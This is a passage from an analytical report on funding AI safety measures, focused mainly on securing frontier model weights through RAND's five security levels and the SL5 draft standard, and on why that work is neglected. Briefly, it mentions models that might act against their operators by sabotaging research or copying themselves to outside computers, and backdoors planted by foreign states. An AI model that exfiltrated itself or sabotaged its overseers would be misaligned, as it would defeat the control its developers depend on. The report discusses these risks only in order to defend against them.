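Other reviewers look for work that is short of money and staff. Michael Dickens reviewed the field for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Its summary of the review describes 34 areas and 77 organisations, but Dickens says he narrowed his search to two areas, advocacy on the risk of extinction from AI and the welfare of animals after transformative AI. He had three months, and spent only an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis. He chose advocacy mainly for its *neglectedness*, meaning how little money and labour a problem receives relative to its importance. His four recommended projects include talking to policymakers and drafting legislation. The summary estimates that spending on getting safety ideas adopted is less than a tenth of spending on research, but it relies on quick estimates, and Dickens says he did not seriously try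 to measure the split.

People who work on extinction risks gave a similar answer in February 2026, when the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees and published 59 responses. Respondents favoured advocacy and policy when asked which fields most deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. This is compatible with the high scores in the IAPS survey, because someone can think technical research is extremely important but already gets a fair share of the money.

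The summit survey shows why it is useful to split respondents by outlook when testing agreement. On work to stop AI systems from seizing power, the average answer leaned slightly towards fewer resources, but people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more and the rest towards fewer. An agreed measure should have majority support in both groups, which an overall average cannot show. The choice of respondents matters too. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and circulated memos promoting one of the priorities that then did well. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

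These exercises overlap more than their headlines suggest. The IAPS respondents and the Singapore contributors both want better tests of dangerous abilities and better monitoring of agents, and confidential computing is near the top of both security rankings by importance. The exercises differ most over whether to pay for research or for adoption, partly because the IAPS survey and the Singapore document exclude policy work. Even so, Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They describe the science for dealing with AI-generated images of child abuse as comparatively mature, and name standardisation and adoption among the main constraints. Because their subject is research, this is fairly strong support for Dickens's view that adoption lags behind.

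### Estimating when a measure would arrive

A funder can estimate a measure's default arrival date by listing who is working on it, finding the longest chain of tasks that must happen in order, and working out a finish date. The funder can then compare that date with forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

The list of who is working can overstate or understate the work being done. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers, describes senior people saying that an institution was "already covered" when, in some cases, one person had given one talk there in 2023. A name on a list doesn't show how many people work on the task, or whether they have money for next year. Funders make this error worse when they treat a second team as a duplicate. Lists compiled from public sources can also miss work inside companies and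 governments, and Dickens expected that important things were happening in AI policy without his knowledge.

For the second step, suppose a project to build the tamper-resistant module for weights needs six months to recruit a team, twelve to design the hardware, nine to make prototypes, nine to attack and repair them, six to get them certified and six to install them. Each task has to wait for the one before, so together they take 48 months. Writing the software takes another 15 months of work, but programmers can do it while others design the hardware and make the prototypes. Hiring more programmers would therefore not finish the project sooner, even though the software may be the most expensive task.

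People often end the chain too early, at the point where a solution exists. Gekker and colleagues point out that distribution, integration and cost can delay security measures even when the technical fix is available. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus by post. Specialists have long recommended this screening and the American government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* observes that it is still not mandatory.

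Other steps become apparent only when someone tries to do the work. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, found one when it was drafting a bill for a new AI safety office and had to choose a department to run it. The obvious host, the national standards agency NIST, does not regulate and did not want to enforce safety rules. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need to create a new regulatory office, a slow step that nobody would have found by reading academic papers.

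The finish date is the start date plus the length of the chain of tasks. If work on the module starts at the beginning of 2027, it ends at the beginning of 2031. But when nobody is working on a measure, the start date is often the least certain part of the estimate. If no founder would come forward until 2029 without a grant, the module would be finished in 2033. A grant that starts the work in 2027 would then save two years, even if every task takes just as long.

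Plans also tend to assume that nothing goes wrong. Venice's flood barrier took about twice as long as planned, and by 2005 the New Orleans hurricane defences were on course to take nearly four times as long as planned. Both projects are well known because they were late, so their overruns are larger than usual, but a funder should still ask how long similar projects took. If the module takes twice as long as planned, it will be ready in 2035. As the earlier example showed, a grant that saves a year and a half can get a measure due in 2031 ready in time, but not one due in 2035.

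Parallel work adds a delay that is easy to overlook. Suppose the hardware has an even chance of being ready by 2031, and so does a separate agreement with AI companies on who will pay for it. If the two are independent, the chance that both are ready by then is one in four. A funder who looks only at the longest chain of tasks will be too optimistic whenever a second chain is nearly as long.

In the last step, the usual mistake is to compare the finish date with a forecast of the wrong event. The median respondent to the summit survey gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, which includes a lot of manual labour. Some respondents said their dates would be one to three years earlier for computer work alone. A defence against hacking is needed well before AI can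 do manual work, so a funder who used the AGI forecast to decide when it must be ready would set the date years too late. In July 2026 Casper and Mindermann reported a broad expectation that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months.

The need date also depends on whose AI causes the harm. Casper and Mindermann cite estimates that models with freely downloadable weights trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months. If a new closed model is worth stealing, its developer needs to secure the weights before training ends. Hospitals and water companies may have up to a year longer to prepare for attackers who use a downloadable model with the same abilities. Two measures against the same ability can therefore have different need dates, so a funder who uses a single forecast for "dangerous AI" would get at least one of them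 wrong.

### Support that nobody acts on

People who endorse a goal often disagree once they see what it would require. Dickens observes that people don't usually object to regulations that are easy to satisfy, only to ones that would impede progress. The IAPS scale can't detect this, because a researcher could give access control a 5 for importance and still oppose a rule that made every experiment take a day longer. A funder who wants to know whether people agree on a measure should therefore tell them who would pay for it, who would enforce it, and how much it would slow down ordinary work. If support then collapses, people agreed on the goal but not on the measure.

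Coalitions sometimes keep their agreement by removing the substance from their statements. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a joint submission that about ten civil society organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, but the final text named no specific risk, for fear that officials would dismiss it. The author's think tank argued for two weeks that the text should name the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

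A policy may have real support and still go nowhere because nobody drafts it or takes it to decision-makers. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, coined the term *orphaned policies* for such ideas and listed eleven. One was a clause, proposed by researchers in 2020, committing AI companies to share out most of the profits from transformative AI. The researchers had suggested brackets for the payments, but Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had written the wording a company would add to its charter. Another was a waiver to let competing developers agree on safety standards without fear of antitrust charges, but nobody had written the letter for an official to sign. He blamed a shortage of people to do such work, and estimated from LinkedIn profiles that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate.

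An orphaned policy often takes little work to move forward, because the next step may be a three-page draft. But a policy can have supporters without being agreed. One reader of Green-Lowe's list thought only three of its eleven policies were clearly good: the antitrust waiver, a crisis hotline between governments, and monitoring of large computing clusters. He liked the profit-sharing clause but didn't think it was urgent. He could not tell whether easier visas for AI researchers would do more good than harm, because of the risk of espionage, and he worried that compulsory insurance might encourage recklessness.

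People can support an idea such as insurance while leaving many of its terms open. Green-Lowe's own group supported it but never settled how much cover to require, how large the deductible could be or which harms to include. Drafting is a fairly cheap way to find out whether people still agree once such details are written down, so it can make sense to fund a draft with a small grant before making a large one for a campaign.

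The same reader argued that there should be many more ideas than drafts, because most ideas should fail. Green-Lowe accepted that there might be five or ten times as many ideas as drafts. He objected to the field spending five or ten times as much *time* on proposing ideas as on drafting them, since drafting is harder.

### Whether consensus passes over better work

A funder who backs only agreed measures will sometimes turn down something better. Suppose an agreed project is certain to do 10 units of good, while a disputed one would do 100 units of good if its supporters are right and 20 units of harm if its critics are. If the supporters have a 25% chance of being right, the two projects have the same expected value. At 40%, the disputed project's expected value rises to 28 units. If a few projects do most of the good, as many grantmakers believe, a funder who avoids disputed projects may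 miss some of the best ones.

Consensus also takes a long time to form. Dickens thought it would be ideal to spend 10 to 20 years building a field of AI policy and to campaign only once its members agreed on what to do, but he argued that by then it would probably be too late. He also wrote that recommendations that are easy to agree with tend to be weak, and he deliberately favored strong ones that depend on contested assumptions. His animal welfare projects would be unlikely to win a vote among the IAPS respondents, but that is little evidence of whether the projects are worth doing.

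However, the 25% threshold depends on knowing how much harm the disputed project could do, and the project's supporters are in a poor position to estimate that. Several funders may also consider the same proposal independently, and since any of them can act alone, a harmful project can go ahead if only the most optimistic funder misjudges it. Wide agreement gives some protection against this. It also makes delay less likely, because a measure with few opponents is less likely to end up in court, as the New Orleans defences did.

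Agreement is therefore better evidence that a measure is safe to speed up than that it is the best thing to fund. A funder can rank agreed measures by how much time a grant would save, and judge disputed projects separately, with an explicit estimate of the harm they might do. A single average score serves neither purpose well, because it would rate datacentre security and evaluation methodology as equally important even though experts disagree about only one of them.

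## What it takes to secure highly capable AI, and how long

Security for highly capable AI is the leading example of an agreed safety measure. How long it takes to build depends on what a developer has to protect and from whom.

### What a developer has to protect

A model's weights are the most obvious target. They are the product of everything the developer spent on computing, data and research. RAND (2024) cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so, and the thief could ignore the developer's restrictions. But the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) fill terabytes of storage, and most work with a model doesn't require direct access to the file. A developer can therefore keep the weights in a few guarded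 places and watch for large transfers.

Training methods are harder to guard because they are small. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an employee can give one away in a conversation or by leaving a screen in view. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance, so a rival with plenty of chips could save years by stealing such methods. The main defence is to divide up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The highest levels of protection could mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to. A developer might reasonably protect its weights against spies and settle for ordinary good security practice for its methods.

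An attacker may also want to alter a model instead of copying it. In a 2025 essay for IFP, Sella Nevo, who worked on both of these RAND studies, describes how a foreign state could plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that it could later exploit in a war. RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft of weights, so a developer that met its highest standard might still need to do more to prevent tampering. The model itself could also be a threat if it acts against its operators' wishes, since it might sabotage their research or try to copy itself to an outside computer.

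### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each security level by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has all the protections of SL1 to SL3. The team sizes and budgets in the table come from AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which summarises RAND's categories of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
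|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | No set number |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | No set number |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees; teams of about 10 | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies; about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states; about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | 8 |

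SL2 consists mostly of good corporate practice, such as encryption, guarded datacentres and regular tests by outsiders. At SL3, a developer also cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and makes everyone else work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. At SL4, it builds the most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software alone. At SL5, it protects the weights as strongly as top-secret government information and keeps them on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when serving users. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 systems as likely to stop the attackers they are designed for, but says only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to do so.

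RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. But they overwhelmingly supported well-built basic security and the hardware shielding known as confidential computing.

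Basic security and confidential computing easily qualify as agreed measures. SL5 as a whole is less certain to qualify, because people who agree that the most capable states should not get the weights can still disagree about whether eight layers of defence are necessary, or enough.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could get hold of a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories. Four categories, covering 15 of the 38, involve ordinary computer security. An attacker can run unauthorised code, obtain someone's login, defeat the system that checks logins, or bypass the defences, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Another category covers five ways specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers.

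The other 18 routes fall into four categories: eavesdropping on equipment or reaching isolated networks, getting physical access, compromising a supplier, and recruiting or pressuring people. Almost half of the list is outside both ordinary computer security and AI, which helps explain why an AI company can't reach the top levels just by hiring more programmers. RAND's experts disagreed most about these 18, partly because academics rarely study them and few attackers use them.

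Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A developer with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed employee. RAND judged that eight of the routes are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that has defended itself only against criminals may have no protection against those routes.

A developer that judges its risk from published incidents will probably underestimate it. RAND found real-world examples of the vast majority of the attack routes, but several national security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

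### What SL5 would involve

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" because no combination of off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several items on its SL5 list did not exist yet. However, RAND had left out anything that required novel research or might prove unfeasible, so the missing items needed engineering rather than scientific discovery. It expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

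The SL5 Task Force has been trying to turn the idea into a plan since March 2025. It wants American AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute, an American nonprofit, hosts the project, whose participants include security staff from AI companies, datacentre operators, chip providers and government specialists.

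*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, dated March 2026. It covers only requirements that take years to meet. The acknowledgements list the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others, but this does not imply that they endorse the draft.

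Its centre is a set of small isolated networks that Thiergart and colleagues call weight enclaves. Each enclave sits inside a single building, and the model trains and runs there. Only code that has passed testing and carries an approved digital signature can run in an enclave. Researchers work on a larger surrounding network, which also has no connection to the outside world. If that network spans several sites, traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

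Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the outgoing link carries at most 100 kilobytes a second. A thief with sole use of the link would need about 230 days to copy the weights, even if nobody noticed. The same link could carry roughly 17,000 words a second, enough for many answers. The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output its users need.

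RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The disruption is clearest when a developer trains one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange huge updates. Under the draft standard, that would mean carrying encrypted disks between buildings. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training unfeasible and ask for better ideas.

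A model on this network could not serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research, and they expect it to get the most value from using its model internally. SL5 will cost the company far more if customers still provide most of its income. To get round this restriction, RAND had proposed a specialised hardware device that would hold the weights and let through only approved kinds of request, but someone would have to develop it first.

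The draft leaves out a great deal. It omits most of the controls that high-security organisations already use, which later versions will add, and it has no measures aimed specifically at AI systems that act against their operators, although many defences against spies would also restrain them. It also leaves some large questions open:

- whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help;
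- whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states;
- whether software can reliably detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model.

The last of these is an unsolved research problem. RAND could avoid such problems because it considered only theft. A standard that also covers tampering, as this one does, requires some work with no predictable finish date.

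### Which steps are slow

**Hardware** probably has the least flexible schedule. Engineers have to put security features into a chip before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. The draft standard calls for chips that can keep data secret from the computer they are plugged into, encrypt what they send each other, and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some of this, and that commercial security designs generally don't address physical attacks. A developer therefore has to persuade a chipmaker to add these features while the design can still change, wait for production, test a sample, and install the chips. If it asks too late, it has to wait for another generation of chips.

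Some of the technology may already exist in secret. Nevo writes that the US government has held back certain anti-tamper techniques because they are sensitive, and proposes that agencies license or release them. This could save development time, but there would still be a wait for a new chip.

**Facilities** also depend on early decisions. The draft standard adapts American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. It requires walls, floor and ceiling to form an unbroken barrier, forbids windows unless safety codes require them, and calls for shielding to block radio emissions that could reveal what the equipment is doing. Builders are asked to include the shielding in the design from the start, as far as practicable. The developer must first decide which threats matter, because a building meant to prevent only the theft of weights needs fewer protections than one that must also prevent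 sabotage. The developer must also decide whether training can span several sites, because if it can't, one site needs enough land and power for all of it. Nevo wants government agencies to study whether they could convert existing buildings, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can convert them at short notice.

**Personnel** security can begin before the building is ready. The draft standard sorts staff into five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. A company can start interviewing and checking people now, but it can't do everything a government can. To go further, it may need a classified contract, an agreement to share information, or a new law, whose timing it doesn't control. Nevo suggests that employment law may need exceptions for AI staff and cites the rules for American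 nuclear plants as a precedent.

**Software** is the easiest area to speed up by adding people. Nevo says leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code, and proposes auditing it, rewriting the weak parts and mathematically proving that key components are sound. Many teams can do this at once on existing machines, and better coding models should help. Keeping very little software inside the enclaves also reduces how much needs the strictest checks. But code that relies on a new chip's security features can't undergo final testing until the chip arrives.

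**Operations** come last, at least in part. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with methods that commercial testers cannot match. The agencies could start with today's systems and teach developers a lot. A full test of an SL5 site, however, has to wait until the chips, building and staff are all in place, and a serious failure could send engineers back to an earlier stage.

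The finish date therefore depends on whichever of the parallel tasks takes longest:

total time = max(chips, building, staff) + installation and testing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chips for a secure site take 36 months, the building 30 and the staff 24, all starting at the same time, and that installation and testing then take another 9. The site is ready after 45 months. If a grant gets the building finished a year sooner, the site still isn't ready any earlier, because the chips take 36 months. Getting the chips a year sooner saves only six months, because the building then takes the longest. A funder can do the same calculation with real figures to find out which task to pay for.

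Working up the security levels one at a time also causes delays. RAND generally advises developers to make each level work well before spending heavily on the next, but it makes an exception for those that have to climb several levels within a few years. It advises them to identify the slow items at the higher levels and start them alongside the easier ones.

### Two years, or five

Nevo's essay proposes a national sprint lasting two to three years. The White House would coordinate the defence, commerce, energy and intelligence agencies, and would start with a study of what a secure datacentre requires. The government would then fund small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train large new ones. Engineers would use the sites to test equipment and train staff. The sites could also handle sensitive government work, and take in a model if its developer discovered after training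 that it was too dangerous to leave where it was.

If the pilots succeeded, full-size facilities would follow, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo gives no completion date for them, so the two-to-three-year figure is not a forecast that SL5 would be in full use by 2028.

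Nevo calls the aim optionality, which means having the tools ready without having to use them all immediately. Developers could carry on as they do now until a model became important enough to justify the inconvenience. People who disagree about when to impose strict security could still agree to prepare for it, so preparing for SL5 is a better candidate for an agreed measure than imposing it.

The option is expensive, though, because shielded buildings and secure chips have to be built before anyone can activate them. It also comes with a deadline. If activation takes six months and the security is needed by the start of 2029, the developer has to decide by the middle of 2028. A developer that waits for proof that a state is attacking it will probably decide too late.

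SecurityWeek reported, apparently from RAND's work, that the necessary measures could take about five years to put in place, including hardware that decrypts weights only inside itself and isolated networks for training and research. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security staff, also mentions five years of research and development. RAND itself says only that some of the efforts "may require years to implement". The two five-year figures may well have the same origin, so a funder shouldn't treat them as independent estimates.

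The estimates point to similar dates. Five years from RAND's 2024 study is 2029, and the Task Force, which started in 2025, is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Nevo's sprint would have ended in 2027 or 2028 if it had begun when the essay appeared. However, the sprint was meant to produce an option, whereas SecurityWeek was describing measures in use. All these dates depend on the slow work starting promptly.

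The Task Force's date is a goal rather than a prediction. Thiergart said in an earlier talk, *Security*, that the option to deploy SL5 was not on track. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that without a special effort, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

### Where the developers stand

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with goals for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry (Anthropic 2026). It argued that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone, and quoted as an example RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible".

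That quotation supports only part of the argument. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends that developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI can automate the work of top research teams. RAND never called SL4 impossible. Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest attackers not bound by an industry-wide safety regime, and that SL4 may not be enough if those include the most capable states. Its separate reason for not acting alone is that a developer that paused while others went ahead would let the least careful companies set the pace.

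Anthropic still says it will delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it hasn't yet matched.

For now the company promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, which it first activated in May 2025. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is not RAND's SL3. One of SL3's main aims is to reduce theft by insiders, but since May 2025 the ASL-3 security standard has excluded threats from sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

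Anthropic is also researching stronger security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in February the company aimed to start one to three "moonshot" projects by 1 April, and that on 2 April it announced it had begun two. One was a small mock-up of its research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks, to find out how much these measures would slow people down. The other was a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would expose an attacker who had secretly altered or replaced the model. Anthropic had also considered a feasibility study of confidential computing throughout a model's development and a pilot of continuous staff vetting, both of which address slow steps towards SL5.

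In May Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of the mock-up from the middle of that month to 30 September, so that staff could work on more general security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. This doubt is serious because isolated networks are the central feature of SL5 and Anthropic would have to work with them, although the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 falls mostly outside that period.

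The results were more encouraging by October. Anthropic (2026) reported in a roadmap update that it had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them and listed the controls it would need. It had begun adding those controls to its working systems and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the matching physical security. The second project had produced a working prototype that checks answers from models in regular use, and a related system for signing the company's internal traffic had caught one harmless error. These are early steps towards SL5, and Anthropic assessed its own progress.

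Nevo's 2025 essay described weaker commitments at other companies. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both descriptions are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to either company's policy at the end of 2026. Written commitments are also weak evidence of how well a company's defences work. The summary of the talk by Anthropic's former employee puts most AI companies at SL2 or SL3, but outsiders can't easily check this because developers have good reason to keep the details of their security from attackers. Anthropic, for example, removes some details from the public version of its roadmap.

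Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If SL5 is necessary from that point and the Task Force succeeds in 2028 or 2029, SL5 will arrive between one and almost three years late. If SL4 is enough, the delay could be much shorter, but Anthropic has not promised to reach SL4 by early 2027. Its broadest security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027, which could also be several months too late.

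## Why security for highly capable AI is neglected

SL5 will probably arrive late, partly because so few people are preparing for it. Abbey Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced work on a shortlist of AI security problems. Most had other duties, and she estimated that their combined effort equaled 40 to 60 full-time jobs.

### One grantmaker's count

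Chaver describes her investigation as relatively shallow and says it does not represent Coefficient Giving's official view. She identified the main kinds of security work that could help prevent a global catastrophe, listed the organisations doing each kind, and estimated how many people at each organisation contributed. She also asked which skills were scarcest. She left out work that depends heavily on machine-learning research, such as studying how models reason.

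Her shortlist contains problems she considers both important and short of people. The first six rows of the table cover the shortlist, and the last four give some of her figures for work she considers better resourced.

| Work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Protecting weights and training methods from theft | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from tampering | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use dangerous abilities | 2–10 |
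| Verifying what large datacentres are computing | 20–30 |
| Getting useful work from AI that may be untrustworthy | 5–15 |
| Preventing, detecting and stopping AI that runs without permission | 1–5 |
| Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 |
| Securing code that AI writes | 120–150 |
| Watermarks, proof of origin and identity checks | 150–200 |
| Measuring AI's hacking ability and setting traps for AI hackers | 70–80 |

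The shortlist rows add up to 88 to 150 people, which fits Chaver's total of about 120. Critical infrastructure alone has at least as many. These figures count everyone who contributes to relevant projects, however little time they spend on them. Chaver says she probably missed independent and secret work.

Chaver's figure for theft clearly excludes most of the people who guard weights today. By February 2024 Anthropic alone had a few dozen security staff and planned to double that number soon, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on its security. Chaver's examples of work on theft are implementing SL5 and writing rules that require strong security. The SL5 Task Force had about 40 members in May 2025, as its co-leader Lisa Thiergart said in *Security*, so it could account for her whole figure. Few of the many people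 who defend AI companies against today's attackers are preparing for the most capable states.

Chaver also has a professional interest in finding a shortage. According to AI Security Forum's *Speakers*, she works on capacity building, which means bringing people and organisations into a field. Her post urges security engineers to apply for jobs and grants. But even if she missed half the people, the total would be 240, a small workforce for preparations that have to cover chips, buildings, staff and software.

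The most neglected areas may not be the best places to look for agreed measures. Chaver thinks hardly anyone outside the AI safety community will work on containing AI that acts without permission, because many policymakers don't yet take the idea seriously. A funder could make a large difference there, but would be backing a more disputed measure than protection against foreign spies.

### Companies bear only part of the harm

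A company that loses its weights loses valuable property, so it has an incentive to protect them. But it won't count most of the harm a thief could do to other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $95 billion, and that a $3 billion security programme would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The programme is worth $0.5 billion to the company and $10 billion to the world as a whole. The company would lose money by paying for it, even though the total benefit is more than three times the cost.

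Tampering can cost a company even less. In his essay for IFP, Nevo points out that a foreign state's hidden backdoor would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime. There are also many possible victims. ARI (2026), an American AI policy advocacy group, warns that a handful of companies build the models that other industries depend on, so a weakness in one model can spread to all the software built with it.

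Nobody has measured how much of the harm from a breach would fall on outsiders, but an older breach shows how it can happen. Chinese state hackers once stole 22 million personnel records from a US government agency. The CIA kept its records in a separate database, but its officers often pose as State Department diplomats. Ladish explains that China could identify them by looking for diplomats whose records were missing from the stolen files. The United States had to withdraw CIA officers from several countries as a result.

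The same incentive problem exists outside AI. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, argues that market forces will not adequately protect America's privately owned infrastructure, because many attackers have the resources of a nation-state and a firm's security spending largely benefits others.

### A company that acts alone falls behind

Companies might still pay for strong security if their rivals had to do the same. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. If he is right, a rival with the same budget that spent nothing on security would have 50% more money for everything else.

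The delay caused by stronger security could matter more than the expense. AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies' safety practices, argues that the main drawback of SL5 would be slower development. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, developers' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing their colleagues down, which rules out some of the strongest measures.

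An agreement between companies would be hard to keep, because outsiders can't see how secure a company is. AI Lab Watch notes that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level even if it wants to. Companies can therefore suspect each other of neglecting security, and those that do have less reason to keep their own promises.

The companies' own policies are the best evidence that competition limits their precautions. In the 2025 versions that AI Lab Watch reviewed, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It could do so only if it announced the change, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stayed more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if a competitor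 went ahead without equivalent protection, and promised that it would then press the American government for regulation. Its 2026 policy, described in the previous section, still makes some precautions depend on what others do.

Such clauses would also suit a company that didn't want to spend money on security. Either way, few of the plans went far enough. DeepMind recommended security levels from SL2 to roughly SL4, reserving SL4 for AI that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. Anthropic said it would eventually protect its model weights against states, but had not specified how.

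### Customers want a different product

Chaver likes security startups because they have to persuade customers to adopt their products, but she warns that what the market wants can fall far short of SL5. Businesses pay to protect themselves. Nevo cites figures showing that the share of companies using AI to manage their cybersecurity rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024. But they have much less reason to pay extra to stop a foreign intelligence agency from copying a model they rent.

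A company would be asking customers to pay more for a service that might even be worse, because a model on the draft SL5 standard's isolated network couldn't serve them over the internet.

The American government is the most likely exception, since it has to worry about foreign spies. AI Lab Watch suggests that strong security might make a company the government's preferred supplier. Nevo reports that the value of federal AI contracts rose almost 1,200% in the year to August 2023, to $4.6 billion. That is much less than the tens of billions he expects secure datacentres to cost.

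Some products that customers will buy today can still help achieve SL5. Chaver favours selling partial protection where early use would make the final system cheaper or more effective. A product that blocks only criminals, and that engineers would have to replace to stop state attackers, would not bring SL5 closer.

### Few people know both worlds

Ladish thinks governments have the best attackers and technology companies have the best defenders. A developer needs both kinds of expertise, because it can't know whether its defences would stop a foreign state until someone with similar skills has attacked them. Commercial testers can't do some of the things a state would do, such as sending spies to work for the developer or breaking into one of its suppliers.

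People find it hard to move between government and AI companies. Governments often can't match technology companies' pay, and their procedures are slow. Thiergart says that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not American citizens. She adds that dividing up information as strictly as most government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. A former intelligence officer who joined an AI developer would therefore have to adapt familiar methods, and might need years to learn which shortcuts are safe.

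Companies can build security teams quickly when they decide to. In 2022 Anthropic's only security staff were Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. Less than two years later it had a few dozen. But Chaver says the shortlist most needs mid-career engineers from frontier developers, large cloud companies and national security agencies. So new organisations have to compete with AI companies for the same people.

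### Funders who cannot judge the work, or pay for all of it

The evidence that AI safety funders lack security expertise is mostly indirect. The field is already short of grantmakers, and a good reviewer of security proposals needs much the same experience as the engineers AI developers are trying to hire. Secrecy also makes proposals harder to review. If an applicant proposes a new way to isolate a datacentre, a company or an intelligence agency may already have developed the same method without disclosing it.

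The usual size of a grant is another obstacle. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in most of the security areas they rated as highly important. Funders can now afford larger grants, but they can't fund all of SL5. If secure datacentres cost $20 billion, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026 would pay for 5% of them.

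Funders can still pay for the early steps. It costs far less to study what a secure building needs than to construct one, and mistakes at that stage can add years to the project. A funder that looks only at the full cost of SL5 might wrongly conclude that it can't contribute.

### Everyone can wait for someone else

An AI company can argue that defending the country against foreign intelligence agencies is the government's job. Officials can answer that model weights are private property that their owners should protect. Philanthropists can point out that companies and the government both have far more money. Because nobody has been given responsibility for security, it is hard to say who has failed when nothing happens. ARI wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would let the government name an agency to lead on the problem.

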